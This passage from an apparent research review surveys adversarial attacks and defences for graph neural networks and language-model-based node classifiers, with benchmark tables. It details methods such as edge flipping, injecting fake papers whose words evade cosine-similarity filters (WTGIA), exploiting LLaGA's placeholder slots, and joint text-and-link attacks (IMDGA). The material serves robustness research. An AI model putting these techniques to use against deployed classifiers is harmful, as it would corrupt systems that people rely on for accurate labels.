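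Four of the five authors, including Ngo, also developed GOttack. The results don't obviously favour it. Against defended models on homophilous graphs, GOttack's average rank was 3.83, compared with 2.09 for Nettack. Ngo and colleagues also criticise GOttack's original evaluation, which used fixed settings and did not repeat the tests on different splits.

Tuning the models mattered more than many differences between attacks. Switching from fixed settings to tuned ones changed an attack's success rate by 5.2 percentage points on average, and by up to 19. Tuned models were usually easier to attack on Cora and CiteSeer, but some were harder to attack on PubMed.

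### Well-connected nodes

The target's number of links made an even larger difference. Across four undefended GNNs and three of the strongest attacks, success rates on Cora averaged 88% for nodes with one link, 61% for five links, 31% for ten and 6% for fourteen. On CiteSeer, the figures were 84%, 47%, 35% and 0%. The decline wasn't smooth. Cora nodes with twelve links had a success rate of 47%, though with a standard deviation of 41 points.

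Ngo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated the danger to real networks, where nodes often have many more links than in Cora. Their conclusion holds for a fixed budget like the one they used, but not for one that grows with the target's degree, as Nettack's originally did. The growing budget is more realistic if owners of popular accounts can add more links than other users without attracting attention.

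Their mix of targets is also biased toward well-connected nodes. One target in five is among the ten best-connected in the test set, and nodes with that many links are rare in Cora. An average over the 50 targets therefore doesn't describe a typical Cora paper, and the results by degree are more useful.

On ogbn-arxiv, only the baseline, PR-BCD and SGA finished within the 120-hour limit. With five flips, SGA made a GCN misclassify 58.7% of targets, compared with 39.3% for PR-BCD and 36.7% for the baseline.

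### How the defences did

The next table gives the average success rate of all seven attacks in the evasion setting with one flip. Chameleon is a network of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages mostly differ in class. RUNG reduces the weight of links between nodes with very different vectors, and GARNET rebuilds the graph from its strongest patterns.

| Model | Cora | CiteSeer | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
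| GCN, undefended | 26.7 | 25.4 | 36.9 |
| RGCN | 26.8 | 22.0 | 25.0 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 20.8 | 19.6 | – |
| GARNET | 18.9 | 20.0 | 13.7 |
| RUNG | 18.6 | 18.6 | 1.3 |
| GRAND | 16.3 | 20.5 | 2.3 |
| GNNGuard | 7.4 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

On Cora, RGCN gave no protection, and the three defences not shown here allowed attack success rates between 22% and 24%. GNNGuard was clearly the best defence on the citation networks. Across Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, the attacks fooled it on 5.5% of targets with one flip and 17.6% with five.

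GNNGuard got a perfect score on Chameleon, but it had deleted every link in the graph and so worked like an MLP, which is a clear case of over-robustness. The success rate counts only nodes that the model labelled correctly before the attack, so it does not measure any accuracy lost by deleting the links.

The baseline did surprisingly well against defended models. In a comparison of three defences on the citation networks, it had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion tests and 18 of 45 poisoning tests. Against GRAND, it had the highest rate in 26 of 30 tests. Ngo and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt how much the more complex attacks have achieved. But those attacks choose flips that fool an undefended surrogate, and a defence can be good at removing those flips. The baseline's random choices aren't tuned in this way, so defences reduce its success rate less.

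### What the benchmark leaves out

Ngo and colleagues excluded attacks designed around a particular defence because they wanted to test the practical case in which neither side knows the other's method. Such adaptive attacks had weakened GNNGuard and other defences, and *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* calls them the gold standard. The paper also accepts that non-adaptive attacks matter for security, since a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model. GNNGuard's 7.4% on Cora is therefore some evidence of how it performs against an attacker who doesn't know the defence, but very little evidence of how it performs against one who does.

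Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD directly on defended models and found only marginal differences from the version that uses a surrogate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because running a gradient attack on the defended model may not be enough. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to modify GNNGuard during the search to get useful gradients.

The benchmark is also transductive, a setting that Gosch, Geisler and colleagues and EvA's developers consider unsuitable for testing evasion. The memorisation problem may affect its evasion results, though not its poisoning results. GRAND, for example, is trained to make consistent predictions on unlabelled nodes, which in this benchmark include the target nodes with their clean neighbourhoods.

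Ngo and colleagues also excluded adversarial training, the defence that did best in the inductive tests of 2023. They did so because it needs a clean graph, which a defender usually lacks under poisoning, but in their evasion tests the defender has a clean graph. Adversarial training has therefore never been compared with the other defences under the 2026 procedure.

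## 2024 to 2026: graphs whose nodes carry text, and classifiers that use language models

Every paper in Cora has a title and an abstract, but most attacks on Cora have represented each paper as a row of 1,433 zeros and ones. Classifiers that use language models take the text as input. On a text-attributed graph, one whose nodes carry text, an attacker can therefore target the same classifier by rewriting words, flipping edges, or both.

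Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Graphs with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, distinguished two ways of using a language model to classify nodes. An *enhancer* turns each node's text into a vector, which replaces the node's row in the feature matrix X, and a GNN then classifies the nodes. A *predictor* outputs the label directly. Its input is the target node's text and a description of the node's neighbourhood, either in words or as extra vectors that the language model processes like words.

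A GNN with an enhancer still averages features over links, so a false link mixes an unrelated node's features into the target's. A predictor's input contains the target's whole text and usually only a few neighbours, so a false link may not be included. However, if an attacker can rewrite the target's text, a predictor has less other evidence to use than the GNN does.

### Better features leave less for the links to do

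Guo and colleagues trained GCNs on several kinds of features and ran a white-box evasion attack on each, so the attacker optimised the edge flips against the features that the victim used. The table gives percentage accuracy on Cora before and after the attack changed 25% of the edges. TF-IDF is a word count that gives rare words more weight, and the last three rows use features from language models.

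| Features | GCN, no attack | GCN, attacked | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78 | 61 | 56 |
| TF-IDF | 81 | 68 | 66 |
| Sentence-BERT | 82 | 72 | 71 |
| E5 | 83 | 70 | 69 |
| LLaMA | 78 | 70 | 67 |

The GCN lost 23% of its accuracy with the bag of words and 10% with LLaMA. The MLP column suggests that language-model features helped mostly because they left less for the links to contribute. With every kind of feature, the attack removed between about three quarters and 95% of the accuracy that the links had added, and the bag of words was near the bottom of that range. Guo and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a model with better features depends less on the structure.

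On an arXiv citation graph, the attack did serious damage even with language-model features. Under the same budget, the GCN lost 62.9% of its accuracy with the bag of words and 44.4% with a fine-tuned LLaMA.

Guo and colleagues found the opposite when they attacked the text, using SemAttack to replace words on 200 nodes in each graph. With fine-tuned LLaMA features on Cora, the attack fooled an MLP on 40.1% of its targets but a GCN on only 4.4%. The GCN averages the altered text with the neighbours' texts, which are mostly clean, so the links that make it vulnerable to edge flips also protect it from altered words. The attack succeeded more often on nodes with few links.

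### Twenty-four models trained on poisoned data

The widest test of enhancers is *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* by Ma, Wang and Yan (2026). They combined eight enhancers with three GNNs (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE) to make 24 victim models, then attacked these with six methods that poison links and three that poison text.

The four graphs were Cora, PubMed, a sample of ogbn-products and a sample of Tape-arxiv23. The last contains computer science papers from 2023 or later. Many of the language models are older than these papers, so their training data is unlikely to include the papers or their subject labels.

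The table shows the accuracy a GCN lost, as a percentage of its accuracy without an attack. Nettack flipped five edges per target, Metattack changed 20% of the edges, and DICE, the random baseline, changed 40%. The "older features" are a bag of words for Cora and ogbn-products, TF-IDF for PubMed and word embeddings for Tape-arxiv23. TAPE prompts GPT-3.5 to explain which class each text belongs to, then fine-tunes a smaller language model on the texts and explanations.

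| Attack and graph | Older features | TAPE | E5 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack, Cora | 32.0 | 21.3 | 28.0 | 30.2 |
| Nettack, PubMed | 20.7 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 12.1 |
| Nettack, ogbn-products | 11.3 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Nettack, Tape-arxiv23 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 18.3 |
| Metattack, Cora | 7.9 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Metattack, PubMed | 14.0 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 16.9 |
| Metattack, ogbn-products | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
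| Metattack, Tape-arxiv23 | 11.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 9.4 |
| DICE, Cora | 15.3 | 13.4 | 9.6 | 10.7 |
| DICE, PubMed | 13.7 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 12.2 |
| DICE, ogbn-products | 16.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| DICE, Tape-arxiv23 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 10.5 | 11.8 |

TAPE and E5 lost less than the older features in every row, and LLaMA did in all but two. But when DICE attacked GATs on Tape-arxiv23, all eight enhancers lost a larger share of their accuracy than the older features did, although they were still more accurate after the attack.

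Ma and colleagues also tested whether leaked labels could explain the advantage. They fine-tuned E5 on training data that overlapped with the test data by 0% to 100%. More overlap raised accuracy under attack but hardly changed the relative drop in accuracy, and E5 kept its advantage even with no overlap.

A more serious problem is that the attacker did not know the victims' features. Ma and colleagues made one altered graph per attack and trained all the victims on it, and they don't say which features their surrogate models used. If the surrogates used the older features, Nettack and Metattack chose the links that most harm a model with those features, which would give a model with different features an advantage that a better-informed attacker could remove. DICE is a partial check because it needs no surrogate or features. The enhancers usually did better against DICE too, so mismatched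 surrogates don't explain all of their advantage. But resistance to random changes is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who optimises against the language model's vectors, as the one in Guo and colleagues' tests did.

Metattack also seems to have been unusually weak here. With a 20% budget, it reduced the accuracy of the GCN with older features on Cora from 81.0% to only 74.6%, whereas Jin and colleagues had measured an accuracy of 48.7% with the same budget.

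Poisoned text did less harm than poisoned links. Ma and colleagues altered only the training texts, which belong to 10% of the nodes. The strongest of the three attacks, MAYA, swaps words and rephrases parts of sentences. Under MAYA, models with the older features lost at most 7.9% of their accuracy. Ma and colleagues conclude that enhancers are more robust to text attacks too, but PubMed is an exception. There, a GCN attacked with MAYA lost 4.7% of its accuracy with E5 and 0.8% with TF-IDF. This may be because a fine-tuned language model can learn something false from the altered texts, whereas altering a text changes only the counts of the words that were altered.

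### Filtering links with a language model

Ma and colleagues' defence builds on GCN-Jaccard. It compares the language-model vectors of linked nodes by cosine similarity and deletes links whose similarity is below a threshold. After Metattack on PubMed, it raised the accuracy of a GCN with TAPE features from 84.9% to 94.2%, slightly above the 93.1% the GCN reached on the clean graph. On Cora, it made almost no difference with TAPE features and added one percentage point with E5 features.

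These results don't show how much the remaining links contribute. On PubMed, 92% of a paper's nearest neighbours in TAPE's vector space share its class, so an MLP, which ignores links, might do about as well on the same vectors, but Ma and colleagues don't report one. The two other defences in the comparison, RGCN and SimPGCN, used the older features, which put them at a large disadvantage. Ma and colleagues also don't test an adaptive attack. An attacker who can compute similar vectors could add only links that pass the filter, the approach that defeated GCN-Jaccard.

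*LLM4RGNN*, the method in *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2024), has a language model judge the edges more directly. It looks for malicious edges and, unlike a filter, also tries to restore important missing ones. The survey *Trustworthy GNNs with LLMs* (2025) presents LLM4RGNN as a response to the finding that GNNs with enhancers still lose considerable accuracy when an attacker changes a large share of the edges.

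### Fake papers that have to make sense

Most injection attacks give a new node whatever feature vector does the most harm. But someone adding a paper to an archive has to upload text, and the defender decides how to turn it into a vector. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Intruding with Words*, tested how effective injection attacks remain when the attacker has to supply text.

On Cora, the best attack that could choose vectors freely cut a GCN's accuracy from 87.2% to 31.1%. Lei and colleagues tried three ways of producing text instead of vectors.

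The first optimises a vector and then uses an inversion model to find a text that would produce it. This mostly fails because few vectors correspond to any sensible text. Re-encoding the inversion model's text gave a vector with an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 to the intended one. Adding Chen and colleagues' similarity term, which draws the injected vectors towards those of real papers, raised this to 0.67. The best version then cut accuracy to 65.8%, but the texts were still incoherent.

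The second method prompts GPT-3.5 to write a harmful paper directly, for example one that mixes the topics of several classes. The texts were readable but did little damage, and accuracy on Cora never fell below 80.8%.

The third method, WTGIA, represents each text as a bag of words, a vector that records which words the text contains. It uses gradients to choose the most harmful words, then has a language model write a text that includes them. With an open model, it can also block words that should not appear. WTGIA cut a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 86.5% to about 48%.

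Lei and colleagues proved how little a similarity filter restricts this kind of attack. Suppose the target contains k words from the vocabulary, the fake paper may contain m, and a defence drops links with a cosine similarity of c or less. The number of words that the fake paper can take from other classes is then at most

m − c·√(m·k)

rounded down, or zero if that is negative. If the target has 16 words, the fake paper has 20 and c is 0.1, the limit is 18. Two words in common with the target are enough to pass the filter.

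Readability was the tighter limit, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who can choose vectors freely. The more words WTGIA required, the smaller the share of them the language model fit into the text. On Cora and CiteSeer, the attack worked best when it required about 10% of the vocabulary, or 50 of 500 words, and requiring more made it weaker.

The fake papers also transferred badly between encoders. Texts that had cut accuracy to 48% with a bag of words left it at about 78% when the defender used GTR, a language model that produces dense vectors. Texts made by inverting GTR vectors were almost harmless to a bag-of-words GCN, whose accuracy stayed at 85% in one test, because most of their odd words were missing from its vocabulary. A defender may therefore gain a lot by keeping the choice of encoder secret, at least until attackers design texts that work against several encoders.

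Replacing the GNN with a language-model predictor also helped. Without any labelled examples, the predictor's accuracy on Cora was 78.6% on the clean graph and 74.8% after the attack. Its accuracy without neighbours was 67.9%, and a defender can always leave the neighbours out, so injected nodes cannot force accuracy below that figure. On PubMed, the predictor scored 89.8% with or without neighbours. But WTGIA had optimised its words against a GNN that used bag-of-words features, so this test, too, is weak evidence of how the predictor would perform against an attacker who targets it.

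### Classifiers that read the neighbourhood

Tests of language models used as predictors have mostly relied on transferred attacks, because gradients through a large language model take a lot of computation and a commercial model may not expose them. Guo and colleagues attacked a GCN with Sentence-BERT features and tested the altered graphs on InstructGLM, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on graphs described in words. Changing 5% of Cora's edges reduced InstructGLM's accuracy by 2.1% and a GCN's by 6.5%. Text attacks succeeded on 1.2% of targets against InstructGLM and 10.2% against the GCN. GPT-3.5, which had no such fine-tuning, did no better than the GCN against altered text. All these comparisons favour the predictors because the attacker designed the changes for a GCN.

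In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) tested two language-model classifiers that encode the graph as vectors. LLaGA lists a node's neighbourhood in a fixed order, and GraphPrompter encodes it with a GNN. In both, the language model stays frozen, and training adjusts only a small network that translates the graph into the language model's input. With 10% of the edges changed, Metattack lowered LLaGA's accuracy on Cora from 89% to 44% in an evasion test. When the small network was trained on the altered graph, accuracy fell only to 79%.

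The order is reversed for a GCN, because Metattack does most of its harm through training. LLaGA's small network may learn to discount the misleading neighbourhoods when it is trained on the altered graph.

On PubMed, the evasion attack lowered LLaGA's accuracy from 90% to 73%. Olatunji and colleagues attribute the difference between PubMed and Cora to Cora being denser. Cora does have a larger share of its possible links, but its average paper has slightly fewer links than PubMed's (3.9 against 4.5). PubMed's texts are a likelier cause, because Lei and colleagues' predictor needed no neighbours on that dataset.

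LLaGA's fixed format is also a weakness. It gives every node the same number of slots for neighbours and fills the unused ones with placeholders. With ten slots, for example, a Cora paper with four links has six placeholders. An attacker can add links that replace these placeholders with unrelated nodes, without displacing any genuine neighbours. In evasion tests on Cora, this cut accuracy to 42% using ordinary nodes from elsewhere in the graph, 36% using one very well-connected node, and 30% using several such well-connected nodes.

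Linking a target to a well-connected node is a weak attack on a GCN. In LLaGA, however, each slot counts equally, and a well-connected neighbour probably does extra harm because its own neighbours fill the next level of slots.

### Thirteen models on graphs they have never seen

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroGAR*, compared the designs on a harder task. They tested 13 "zero-shot" models, which train on some graphs and classify the nodes of a different graph into new classes, without using any labels from that graph. The table gives the average relative loss of accuracy, in per cent, over six graphs and three budgets.

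| Attack | GNN-based models | Language models given the graph in words | Language models given encoded graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge flips | 18.37 | 3.10 | 2.45 |
| Injected nodes with text | 19.22 | 0.69 | 7.01 |
| Rewritten text | 8.28 | 21.19 | 20.27 |

This pattern fits the classifiers' designs, since GNNs depend on the links and language models depend on the target node's own text. Edge flips hurt stronger language models less than they hurt Vicuna, an older and weaker model, but rewritten text hurt them more.

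Some of the individual figures are less informative than they look. LLaGA, in the last column, had an accuracy of only 14.8% on Cora before any attack. That is about what random guessing achieves with seven classes, so its accuracy had little room to fall, and it rose slightly when the attacker flipped edges. The edge flips also came from a GCN with Sentence-BERT features rather than from LLaGA. When Olatunji and colleagues attacked a version of LLaGA trained on Cora itself, its accuracy halved.

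The losses from text attacks mostly reflect how many nodes were attacked. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the texts of 10%, 20% or 40% of the test nodes. If every rewritten node became an error and nothing else changed, the average loss would be 23.3%. The language models given the graph in words lost 21.2%, so the rewriting must have made roughly nine in ten of the affected predictions wrong.

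These may not all have been real errors. The instructions were to move the text away from its predicted class while keeping a similar length and fluency, and Zhang and colleagues mention no requirement to preserve the meaning. If a new abstract describes a paper on another subject, the classifier is right to change its answer.

Zhang and colleagues also tried GNNGuard and GCN-Jaccard's filter on zero-shot models. Neither helped consistently, and they sometimes lowered accuracy on clean graphs.

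### Changing links and words together

If clean text protects a model from false links, and clean neighbours protect it from false text, an attacker should do more damage by changing both. *GRAPHTEXTACK* found that attacks on links alone or text alone did modest damage to GNNs with enhancers, so it injects nodes and optimises their links and content jointly. It uses no surrogate, on the grounds that a surrogate can't approximate the language model's vectors well enough.

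Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs*, designed a joint attack on existing nodes, IMDGA, that needs only the victim's outputs. It starts by finding the words that matter most to the predictions for a node and its neighbours, using Shapley values. The Shapley value of a word is the average change in the model's score when that word becomes visible, over all the ways of masking the others. Suppose a text has two words, "neural" and "network", and the model's score for the correct class is 0.9 with both, 0.8 with "neural" alone, 0.5 with "network" alone and 0.3 with neither. The value of "neural" is then

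½·[(0.8 − 0.3) + (0.9 − 0.5)] = 0.45

and that of "network" is 0.15. A text of 100 words has far too many combinations to try them all, so the attack has to economise, partly by working on a small selection of nodes.

IMDGA then uses a masked language model, which predicts missing words from their context, to generate replacements for the important words. It scores each replacement by how close the classifier's top two classes become, summed over the node and its neighbours, with extra weight if the replacement changes a label. An ordinary text attack would count only the effect on the text it alters. Finally, IMDGA removes the links that most support the target's correct label. Fan and colleagues report that IMDGA was more effective and harder to notice than existing attacks.

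Ma and colleagues tried a simpler combination, training GCNs on graphs altered by Metattack and texts altered independently by MAYA. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Graph and features | Metattack alone | MAYA alone | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, older features | 6.4 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Cora, E5 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| PubMed, older features | 12.1 | 0.7 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
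| PubMed, E5 | 8.4 | 4.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Tape-arxiv23, older features | 6.7 | 4.6 | 11.3 | 8.6 |
| Tape-arxiv23, E5 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 7.6 |

On PubMed with E5, the combined attack did 3.3 points more damage than the sum of the two separate attacks. This would be expected if intact text had been compensating for altered links, and intact links for altered text. The excess was only about one point on Tape-arxiv23 and practically zero in the other four rows. Joint attacks are usually stronger than single ones, but these results don't show that the two kinds of change generally reinforce each other.

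The linear GCN shows where any reinforcement comes from. If edge flips change Â² by F and rewritten text changes the features by ΔX, the scores become

(Â² + F)(X + ΔX)W = Â²XW + FXW + Â²ΔXW + FΔXW

The second term is the effect of the flips alone, and the third is the effect of the new text alone. The last term is their interaction, which comes from new text passing along altered links. It can help or hinder the attacker, and an attacker who chooses the flips and the text separately doesn't control its sign.

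Methods have moved in both directions between graphs and text. In 2024, Geisler and other researchers applied relaxation methods developed for edge flips to the inputs of language models.

Changing a link differs from changing a word, although the attack methods are similar. A synonym swap changes evidence directly, whereas a new link has no content of its own, and the harm it does depends on the features of the node at its other end. The two are most alike when a predictor receives a node's neighbourhood as text, because a false link can then insert another paper's text into the prompt. Even then, in Zhang and colleagues' tests, these predictors largely withstood irrelevant text from false neighbours as long as the target's own text was intact, but failed on most of the nodes whose own text the attacker rewrote.
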